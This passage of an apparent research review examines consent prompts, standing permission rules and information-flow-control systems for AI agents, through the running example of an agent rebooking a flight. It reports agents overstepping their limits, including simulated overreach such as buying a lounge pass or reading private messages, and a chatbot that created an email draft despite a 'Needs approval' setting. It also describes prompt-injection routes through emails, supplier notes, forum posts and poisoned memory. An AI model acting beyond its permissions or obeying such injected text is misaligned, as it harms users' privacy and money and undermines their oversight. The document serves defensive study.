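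People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the error. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent on the task was a better indicator. People averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

In Dissanayake's study, advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the errors and beginners 16.7%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Technical experience gave people no protection in the study by Li and colleagues. This may be because Dissanayake's participants were examining code, which they knew about, while many of Li's attacks were outside code. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many errors Dissanayake's participants fixed.

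An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 undetected errors that came straight after a task in which the check had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat that result as suggestive. Participants fixed 27.8% of the errors in the first half of the study and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. People who approve an agent's data flows rarely get that kind of feedback. For example, if Seatchange misuses Dana's passport number, she may never connect the misuse with the button she pressed.

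These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had minutes to work on each task and a written list of what the code should do, both of which someone answering a consent prompt usually lacks.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to Dana's situation. It tested 16 kinds of dark pattern, meaning interface designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, on shopping, social media and video sites. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. They oversaw it by watching recordings, which they could skip to show that they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

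Overseeing the agent generally helped people avoid manipulations. According to the paper's text, people fell for fewer manipulations in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. People often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

Participants also noticed less of what was on the page when they oversaw an agent. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen had to guess why the agent acted as it did, which left them less attention for the page. Li and colleagues describe a similar change when people delegate, from asking whether something is safe to asking whether it is done.

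Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm, for instance before placing an order. This supports using consent prompts, at least when they are infrequent and come at important moments. But examining an action didn't always lead to the right decision. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator worked through the same 16 tasks alone, avoiding 11 of the manipulations and stopping to ask the user about the other five. The next table shows how often people avoided those five.

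| Manipulation | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only looked compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information disguised or hidden | 20.0% | 33.3% |

People overseeing Operator avoided each of the other 11 manipulations at least 90% of the time, but Operator had already avoided those without help. The person's judgement mattered most in the five cases where the agent handed over the decision, and in three of those, at least half of the participants chose wrongly. Only about 11 people judged each manipulation in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

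Many participants accepted unnecessary registration for what seemed a good reason, since they had come to expect it from other websites. As one participant put it, "Some websites require you to create login credentials in order to post." Dana has probably typed her passport number into many airline forms. If the agent asked about the optional box on Seatchange's page, she could fully understand the question and still say yes, because airlines usually ask for the number.

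## Rules set in advance and redesigned prompts

If Dana would say yes to the optional passport box out of habit, the agent could help her in two obvious ways. It could have her settle some questions before it starts, so that it asks less often and she has more attention for the remaining prompts. Or it could ask a better question and include the facts she needs to answer it.

Systems that ask less often usually rely on standing rules, which are permissions that the user sets once and the system applies to later actions. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot, it offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Other agents ask the user to approve a whole plan, as the coding agent Devin does, according to *Reframing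 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that predicts the user's choices, an idea that a later section covers.

In the one experiment that compares them directly, prompts were a stronger safeguard than standing rules. Standing rules might be expected to work better, because Dana would set them calmly, not in the middle of a booking.

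### Supervising an agent for a day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through one day of tasks, as it sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. The agent attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

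Everyone saw the same actions in the same plain words, but three groups made their decisions differently:

- One group allowed or denied every action.
- A second group relied on a language model, which let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the user.
- A third group set four standing rules before the day began, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell under none of the rules and ran automatically.

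| | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means they let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. The adjusted gap between standing rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

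Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but setting them took time, so the overall time saved was small enough to be due to chance. No group reported feeling reliably more in control than another.

In the model review group, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the user, along with only three that the tasks required. Seven in ten prompts were therefore about something users hadn't asked for, yet they still approved 46.1% of those. This group did not do much better than the one that was asked to approve every action, which suggests that fewer and more relevant prompts are not enough to restore people's scrutiny.

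### What happened to the rules

The third group chose "Ask me first" for 114 of its 140 rules. Only 26 rules set a decision in advance, 16 of them "Never" and 10 "Do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "Ask me first" for all four of their rules.

These people faced 245 attempts at overreach in total. The rules blocked 31 and let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, of which people approved 133 and denied 66. So people had manually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

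This group was also more likely than the others to approve an action once it came back as a prompt. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it.

| Overreach action | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
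| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this could be due to who saw the prompts. Someone firmly against an agent reading her messages could choose "Never" and would then see no prompt, so the third column covers the more willing people. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% in the first table includes everything the "Never" rules blocked.

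Yan can't say why the approvals were so frequent. Perhaps people who have told a system to ask first feel they have already been careful.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected what people approved. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions such as whether the agent should read their financial accounts, "which you didn't ask it to open". The later prompt said only that the agent wanted to read their recent bank transactions. In the standing-rules group, people approved 24 of the 56 prompts about a kind of overreach that they themselves had earlier said the agent should never commit. They may have had good reasons, but the prompts also didn't remind them that they hadn't asked for the action.

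### Why "ask" is a reasonable choice

Suppose Dana had to set the same four rules before her agent rebooked the flight. If she lets the agent use private information automatically, it can send her whole visa application to Seatchange. If she forbids this, it can't enter her passport number even where the airline needs it. "Ask me first" avoids both problems, but then she gets the same prompt she started with.

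The rule categories were too broad for many of these decisions. Three of the four categories included both required actions and overreach, so neither "Never" nor "Do it automatically" would have been right throughout the day. The "Never" rules that people set blocked 11 required actions along with the 31 cases of overreach.

Breadth is only part of the explanation. None of the day's tasks required private information, so choosing "Never" for that category wouldn't have blocked any of them. Yet only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "Ask me first". They couldn't know in advance what the tasks would require, and Dana couldn't either.

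Enforcing a firm rule also requires software that can identify which actions the rule covers. Yan built a prototype in which a language model assigns each tool to categories based on its description. In a simulation with "Never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. These errors didn't affect the experiment's results, because it used categories fixed by hand, but they would affect a real product.

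### How far to trust the comparison

Yan worked alone and used a simulation in which nobody's money or messages were at risk. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the study can't show that writing rules made people more permissive.

Assignment was only partly random. More than half of the standing-rules group joined late, when every new recruit went into that group. Among the 94 people whom the software assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approving each action was 25.0 points, with an interval of 9.8 to 40.2. The late recruits therefore didn't create the gap, but only 16 of those 94 people had set rules, which is a small number for such a surprising finding.

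The study's definition of a mistake is also debatable. If a user approves $12 travel insurance that she forgot to request but is glad to have, the study counts her approval as a failure to block overreach, which it was under the terms of the task. This issue affects all three designs, so it casts more doubt on the absolute percentages than on the differences between them.

### Sixty per cent here, 13.6% there

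People without software backgrounds who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while the 1,053 professional testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. These rates aren't directly comparable because the two studies set very different problems.

Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, so someone who had just turned down a lounge pass had reason to watch for the next unwanted purchase. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, each saw one dangerous command, some after more than 50 routine prompts.

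The wording was also easier to understand, because "Read your private messages" is plain English, whereas even a programmer can find a shell command hard to interpret. Each session had only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each, so people had little time to get tired or bored. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", while for Anthropic's testers the prompts interrupted other work.

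One difference works in the opposite direction, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while a traveller might welcome some of Yan's overreach. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, for example. Excluding that call, the people who reviewed every action by hand blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Dana's situation partly resembles both studies. Her prompts could be as plain as Yan's, but harmful requests would probably be rare, and after some months she would have answered many harmless ones. It seems safer to expect her to do worse than 60%, though not necessarily as badly as 13.6%.

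### How rules widen in use

Yan's participants set their rules before answering a single prompt. Programmers often write theirs after hundreds, and the results look quite different.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A shell is the program that carries out typed commands. According to Anthropic, 5% of these rules allowed any shell command, and another 43% covered interpreters, which are programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. An agent that can run Python freely can use it to delete files or send them to a stranger, so a rule like this permits nearly everything.

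Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The first reading seems more natural, and it would mean that nearly everyone with a rule had an almost unlimited one. The second would mean that just under half of those with a rule did, or about a quarter of all users. Either way, the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

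Many users went further than writing a rule. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

These figures show what users permitted, not how often accidents followed. A programmer with backups and nothing secret on her machine might sensibly allow Python. But it seems unlikely that so many users worked out what an interpreter rule permits and decided they wanted all of it. More likely, Python commands kept triggering prompts, and users added the rule to stop the prompts.

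Yan's participants, by contrast, chose "Do it automatically" for only 10 of their 140 rules. Programmers who use agents all day are a different group, so this doesn't prove that people loosen their rules over time. But Dana could easily loosen hers. She might start with "Ask me first" and, at the twentieth prompt about a hotel website, notice a button that would stop further prompts.

A system that learns from the user's earlier answers could speed this up. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that 33.6% of the practitioners who answered its questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. It warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. Yan suggests a more cautious version, in which the system responds to repeated approvals for one recipient by proposing a rule for that recipient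 only. The user would have to confirm the rule, and messages to anyone new would still need approval. This limits the harm a mistaken rule can do, but a tired user may confirm the rule as readily as she approved the messages.

Loose permissions can also be hard to take back. Michael and Roesner found that once a session of Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop computers, had access to a folder, the user couldn't withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user returned. Of 21 research proposals they reviewed, only six clearly let people change or cancel a permission later.

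They also found a setting that did less than its label suggested. When set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. Only blocking or disconnecting the tool could prevent this.

### Permissions with narrower limits

An "always allow" option would be better if it covered less, and many practitioners want that narrower scope. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56.1% asked for finer control over permissions or resources, and 22.4% said they refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each request. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly.

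*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind called ConLeash, which sits between an agent and its tools. For every attempted action, it describes where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting.

The system lets an action run without a prompt only if its source, destination, sensitivity and effects are each no broader than an existing permission allows. A permission to read a folder therefore covers reading a file inside it, but not reading a neighbouring folder or deleting the file.

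Suppose Dana has let her agent copy details from her booking emails into the airline's own site. The agent now reaches Seatchange's form.

| | What Dana has allowed | What the agent wants to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Emails in her "Flights" folder | A visa application outside that folder |
| Destination | petrelair.example | seatchange.example |
| Sensitivity | Ordinary | Sensitive |
| Effect | Read, and fill in forms | Read, and fill in forms |

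The action goes beyond her permission in three ways, so ConLeash would pause and show a prompt. An ordinary "Always allow" for filling in forms would have allowed it. The prompt would offer narrower and broader choices, such as allowing this document to go to this site once or every time. If Dana chose "every time", a later attempt to send the document to a hotel would still trigger another prompt.

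Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language. A language model translates each one into a formal rule, and the software tests the rule on examples before accepting it. No approval can override an accepted rule. The software also tracks sensitive data from file to file, so an agent can't get around a prohibition by compressing a document and sending the copy.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow". In screening, 13 of them had said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Lasting permissions made up 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, but every lasting permission in ConLeash had a limit. Because of earlier permissions, 41.9% of the agent's actions ran without a prompt. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

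They also wrote 48 prohibitions, of which ConLeash enforced 45. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret, though many people would phrase a prohibition that way.

These figures show that people liked and used limited permissions, but not that they refused the right requests. When an action crosses a limit, ConLeash asks the user to decide, as "Ask me first" did in Yan's study, where people approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The sample was also small and recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and one of the researchers was on the video call throughout, which may have made participants more polite about the researchers' system.

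The evidence that ConLeash detects boundary crossings is stronger. Li and colleagues replayed 1,435 actions from 50 real sessions by six developers, and ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 crossings (95.5%). "Always allow" detected none. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, but it looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has already agreed to. The researchers used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to decide what counted as a crossing, so the comparison favours ConLeash.

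ConLeash's limits might still be too wide for Dana. Its sensitivity label has only two values, and its narrowest limits in the tests were particular resources, such as one file or one recipient. If she allowed the visa application to go to Seatchange, the permission could cover her address and employer as well as her passport number. ConLeash also delayed each action by nearly five seconds while a language model described it. The rule check itself took about eight milliseconds, and the researchers expect that preparing descriptions in advance would remove most of the wait.

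### Showing what an action would complete

Even a perfectly scoped prompt can fail to show the problem if the harm comes from several steps together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient, the file has an ordinary name, and the user has allowed the agent to send emails. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

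Their remedy, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a record of what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own account. Whenever the agent makes a new file, the software assumes that it may contain something from every source the agent used to make it. Before an important action, the prompt then shows four things:

- the user's original instruction, word for word
- the exact action, including the file and the recipient
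- one statement of what the action would do, given the earlier steps
- the recorded events behind that statement, which the user can open and check

Dana could have told her agent, "Give the booking site my passport number and nothing else." The agent might then open her visa application, save some of it as trip-details.pdf, compare a few flights, and ask to upload that file to seatchange.example. An ordinary prompt would give her no reason to object. The ledger would show her instruction and that the agent made the file from her visa application, so she would have good reason to look inside it.

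She would need to look, because a file containing only the passport number would have the same history. The ledger's cautious statement would therefore be the same whether or not the agent had obeyed her.

Hossain and colleagues tested the idea on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
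|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People made better decisions when they had more facts. They approved harmful requests less often with the full log than with the short description, by 22.5 percentage points. This is the more solid half of the result, and it fits what happened when Althobaiti's participants got a full report on a web address.

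The ledger's own effect is less certain. It contained the same facts as the log, organized by consequence instead of time. After adjustment, people using the ledger approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people using the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. The arrangement probably helped, but these data can't rule out that it had no effect.

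It also seemed to give no help when users had to follow a dependency through several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each display. The number of decisions is small, but the result is a concern for a design meant to make a chain of events understandable. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for these cases and a diagram or step-by-step explanation might work better.

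The study's even split between harmful and legitimate requests makes the trade-off look better than it would be in ordinary use. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people approved each kind at the same rates as in the study, moving from the short description to the ledger would prevent about three harmful approvals and add about 58 refusals of legitimate requests. The difference in legitimate approvals was small enough that the true number of added refusals could be much lower. The added reading time is easier to predict. At the median speed, reading 100 ledger prompts would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 for the short ones. An agent could use a prompt like this before it sends a passport number, but using one before every click would be impractical.

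In the study with volunteers, the ledger's statements were also always correct. In a separate test, the software that would produce them detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. It marked eight cases, six of them violations, as having too little evidence to decide. Missed violations matter more here than with an ordinary prompt, because someone who reads a tidy summary with nothing alarming in it may stop looking. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they notice.

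Dana could use both designs together, with ConLeash reducing the number of prompts and the ledger explaining those that remain, though neither study tested this combination. The ledger would still need a stated restriction to compare the agent's action with. Every user in the experiment had given one, but Dana only told her agent to rebook her flight. A prompt that repeated this instruction would give her nothing to check the upload against.

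## Asking users to mark sources as trusted

Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, attaches restrictions to the data, so Dana doesn't have to state them in her request. Each piece of data has a trust label showing whether its source is trusted and who may receive it. Software updates the labels as the agent combines data, and blocks actions that would break its rules.

In some designs, the user assigns the labels, while in others the user only decides when the software may override a label.

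### Labels, and what happens when data mix

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each label two parts, which match the two meanings of trust in Dana's rebooking. The integrity part says whether the data is fit to act on. It is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a mixture takes the worse of the two:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

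The symbol ⊔, called "join", gives the label for the result of combining two pieces of data. If either piece is untrusted, so is the result, because it is hard to tell which parts of its input a language model relied on.

The confidentiality part is a set of permitted readers. A mixture may go only to people who could read every ingredient, so the join keeps the readers that the sets have in common:

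- {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The agent's context also has a label, which is the join of the labels on everything the model has read so far. Whatever the model produces next gets that label, including its decision to use a tool.

Before the agent uses a tool, the software checks the labels. Suppose the agent wants to send data d to a set of recipients C, and R(d) is the set of permitted readers of d. There are two basic rules:

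- **Trusted action:** the decision to send, and the choice of C, must both have the label T.
- **Permitted flow:** C ⊆ R(d), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

The trusted action rule prevents an injected instruction from causing the action. Under the permitted flow rule alone, an injection could still make the agent send something, but only to people who are already allowed to read it. A system can require both rules or just one.

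### Rebooking the flight under these rules

Suppose Dana had once emailed the visa application to a consulate. The software might then label the agent's sources like this:

| What the agent has read | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | T | Everyone |
| The email about the cancelled flight | U | Dana, Petrel Air |
| The visa application | T | Dana, the consulate |
| All three together | U | Dana |

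The email is untrusted because anyone can email Dana. The agent took the address seatchange.example from it, so the destination is untrusted as well. When the agent tries to submit the passport number, the trusted action rule fails because the destination and the context both have the label U. The permitted flow rule fails too, because Seatchange isn't in the set {Dana}. The software blocks the form.

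Permitted flow would also fail if the agent sent the number to Petrel Air, even though Petrel Air has had it since the original booking. The label records who could read a particular document, not who already knows the facts in it.

Dana can endorse the email, which relabels it from untrusted to trusted. The destination and the context then become trusted (T), so the trusted action rule passes. The permitted flow rule still fails, because endorsing an email doesn't change who is allowed to read a passport number.

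If the system requires both rules to be met, Dana must separately allow Seatchange to read the number. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a system for agents of this kind that accepts either rule for tools that send data out, because the user probably wanted a decision that was based only on trusted information. Under that rule, Dana's endorsement of the email would let the agent send the number, or even the whole visa application, without asking her again. Her answer about whether an email was genuine would also determine who gets her passport details.

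Integrity and secrecy can be kept separate. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for agents in which endorsement changes only the integrity part of a label, and proves that the language's secrecy guarantee still holds when endorsement is used.

### Keeping the planner away from the email

Once an agent reads a single untrusted email, its context is labeled untrusted for the rest of the task, and the trusted action rule blocks nearly every consequential action. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more sources can't fix this, because each new source can only make the label stricter.

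Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, deal with this by dividing the work between models. A planner model receives the user's request and chooses the actions. A separate model with no tools reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or a link. The planner can pass these values to a tool without seeing their contents.

In CaMeL, the planner writes a program that carries out the task. Kolluri and colleagues note that this plan cannot depend on what the tools return, which prevents attackers from influencing it but makes some tasks impossible. Dana's agent could plan to extract a link from the airline's email and open it, but if the email said, "Call us if you are travelling with a pet," the planner would not see that instruction.

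The envelope doesn't make its contents trustworthy. A destination from an untrusted email keeps the label U, so the software must still block the passport number or ask someone about it.

CaMeL's tracking also has gaps, according to Garby and colleagues. A program could set a variable called "rich" to true and change it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, even though its value reveals this. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, CaMeL completed half as many tasks with its policy checks switched on.

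FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It hides a result from the planner only if the result would worsen the context's label. If the planner needs the hidden content to continue, it can either read the result, which worsens the label, or send the other model a restricted question about it. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker very little room for instructions, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it.

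With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Its formal guarantee covers information that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. This limitation matters because agents in the *AgentTell* experiments revealed private facts through their choices.

### Who assigns the labels

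Of the three systems, CaMeL requires the most from users, at least in principle. In their survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian write that it relies on end users to label the tools or agents they trust, and refuses any left unlabelled. They call this a strong assumption about what users can do.

FIDES gets its labels from notes that tools attach to their results, and it treats the user's own messages as trusted by default. The survey puts FIDES among the designs whose labels need a security expert. PRUDENTIA runs on top of FIDES and uses the same labels, but it also requires the user to decide whether to endorse.

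How many decisions reach the user is harder to say for the older systems. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations allowed no human help, so a blocked action simply counted as a failed task. They propose a measure called HITL load, where HITL stands for "human in the loop":

- HITL load = Σ v(i)

Here v(i) is the number of actions in task i that the rules would not allow without a person, and the sum covers every task the agent completed. The table gives results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

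| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no human decision | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Labels only | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA does better mainly because its planner can see the labels and the rules, so it can look for a way to do the task without breaking the rules. Before it opens an envelope, it has to explain why and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It then chooses whether to ask the user to endorse the contents or to open them without endorsement.

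In one test, the user wanted a summary of three appointments and a link for resetting a password. Because the planner only had to report back, it opened the text without asking anyone. If the task is to complete a ten-item to-do list in a harmless email, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten separate approvals.

The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed more decisions than FIDES (23.8 vs. 7.8), though it also completed more tasks (61.4% vs. 56.3%).

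Nobody answered these requests. The researchers counted a decision wherever the rules called for one and assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request. They left out failed tasks, in most of which the agent kept retrying blocked actions, although a real user would have seen at least some of the prompts from those tasks. Their finding that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo also relies partly on the assumption that a person would notice and stop every harmful action.

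Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people tire of confirmations and leave the design of the prompts to future work. Fewer prompts might tire people less, but in Yan's experiment they didn't lead people to block more overreach.

### How much one "yes" covers

PRUDENTIA reduces the number of decisions users make by making each one broader. In other designs, each approval covers less. PerMIT (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects the memory that an agent keeps between sessions, and its user approves one exact value for one tool. In APPA, an approval covers a single action exactly as the software displays it and changes no labels. A fixed rule, a person or another model can give the approval.

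| System | What the user approves | How far the approval reaches |
|---|---|---|
| PRUDENTIA | A source, such as the airline's email | Everything the agent does with it in the task |
| PerMIT | An exact value for one tool | Later uses of that value with that tool |
| APPA | One exact action | That action, once |

Dana would find APPA's question the easiest to understand: may the agent send this passport number to seatchange.example now? She would have to answer a similar question for every other blocked action, though. PRUDENTIA's question comes up only once, but she would have to vouch for an entire email, including any line she didn't read.

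A less obvious weakness of PerMIT's middle course is that separate approvals for the same tool can combine. Suppose Dana approves her passport number for the form-filling tool while booking with Petrel Air. A month later, she approves a hotel's address for the same tool. The agent may now send the passport number to the hotel without asking, because she has approved both values for that tool. Jiang and colleagues say that an approval isn't tied to a task, a purpose, a time or the other details of the action. In Nissenbaum's terms, Dana approved a type of information without restricting the recipient.

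### A theorem that depends on the user

A computer has checked PerMIT's main mathematical proofs, so PerMIT is a good case for seeing exactly where a software guarantee ends.

PerMIT trusts only what the user typed and what somebody has confirmed. Everything else that enters memory, including every web page and every tool's output, starts out untrusted, and the planner can't read it. When the agent wants to use such a value, PerMIT displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and waits for an answer. Its Action Integrity theorem says that if a value v reaches a sensitive tool t, then one of two things is true:

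- the user typed v, or
- the user accepted exactly v for exactly t.

To infer from this what the user wanted, Jiang and colleagues must assume that a user accepts v for t only if they intend exactly v to be authorised for t. When the software shows several values on one page, the assumption applies to each value separately.

The experiments described earlier contradict this assumption. People who reviewed every action approved about 40% of the overreach in Yan's study and 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Participants in the study by Hossain's team approved 32.5% of the harmful requests when shown the full log, the closest match to PerMIT's display.

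If people accept things they don't intend, the computer-checked part of the theorem is still true, but it shows only that no untrusted value reached a sensitive tool unless somebody pressed "accept". It no longer shows that Dana wanted her passport number sent. The guarantee is still useful, because an injected instruction can't send the number without asking her, and if something goes wrong, a log records what she saw and how she answered.

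The remaining risk is roughly a product:

- chance of harm = (chance that a harmful value reaches the user) × (chance that the user accepts it)

The software can make the first number small, but the proofs don't cover the second, and an attacker may get several tries. If people accept 32.5% of harmful values and each decision is independent, an attacker who shows a user three harmful values has about a 69% chance that the user accepts at least one. At the rate for Anthropic's testers, the chance is over 99%.

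Jiang and colleagues also tested the worst case, a user who accepts everything. They used attacks from the Trojan Hippo benchmark, in which malicious text sits in an agent's memory until a later session. The table compares this setup with an ordinary memory system that has no defence.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | PerMIT, accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
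| GLM-5 | 10% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% |

With a simulated user who always answered correctly, PerMIT's figure was 0% for all four. So most of the protection here came from keeping the malicious text away from the planner, and even a very poor reviewer did limited damage. This result is encouraging, but the attacks were not designed to get past a person at a confirmation screen. Jiang and colleagues leave the search for attacks tailored to the reviewer as an open problem, and they didn't measure how much effort the confirmations would take a human.

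The assumption is also about what the user intends, even if that intention rests on a false belief. Dana may intend her passport number to go to seatchange.example because she wrongly believes that it works for Petrel Air. She would satisfy the assumption and the theorem would hold, even though a stranger would have her passport number.

### A trusted site full of strangers' words

The flight example left out Seatchange's booking page, which the agent has to read to fill in the form. That page is also untrusted, so Dana would have to endorse it too or find another way to label it.

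Marking a whole site as trusted also covers text that the site's owner didn't write. If Dana marked petrelair.example as trusted, she would never be asked about it again, but an airline's page may carry travellers' reviews, adverts from an outside network and questions from other customers. Her webmail is the clearest case, because she may trust the provider completely while anyone who knows her address can put text on the page.

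The WASP benchmark tests agents on simulated versions of GitLab, where programmers share code, and Reddit, a discussion forum. It places attacks in forum posts and descriptions of software problems, which any user of such a site can write. The attacks hijacked agents with no special defence in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and the site. If a user had marked all of Reddit as trusted, the label would have covered the attacks posted there too.

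Kolluri and colleagues avoided this by labelling parts of pages. They marked the site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted and everything that users had written as untrusted, and hid the untrusted text from PRUDENTIA's planner. No attack succeeded, and the system never had to ask a person to make a decision.

But the tasks suited this approach unusually well. The agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and it could do both without knowing what anybody had written. Picking a hotel from its reviews would be different, because the agent would need to know what the reviewers had written.

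The method also needs software that can tell which parts of a page came from strangers. The researchers could work this out for two familiar sites, but pages on the open web don't reliably mark who wrote what. And a site's own buttons deserve trust only if the site does, because a fraudster who sets up a fake booking page, such as the one at seatchange-desk.example, writes its buttons too.

Users can't realistically fill this gap by labelling sources themselves. Dana sends her agent to a page so that she doesn't have to visit it, so she won't label each review there. If she gets a prompt about whether she trusts petrelair.example, she'll think of the airline and say yes. She'll be right about the airline, but her answer would wrongly label the advert beside the timetable as trusted too.

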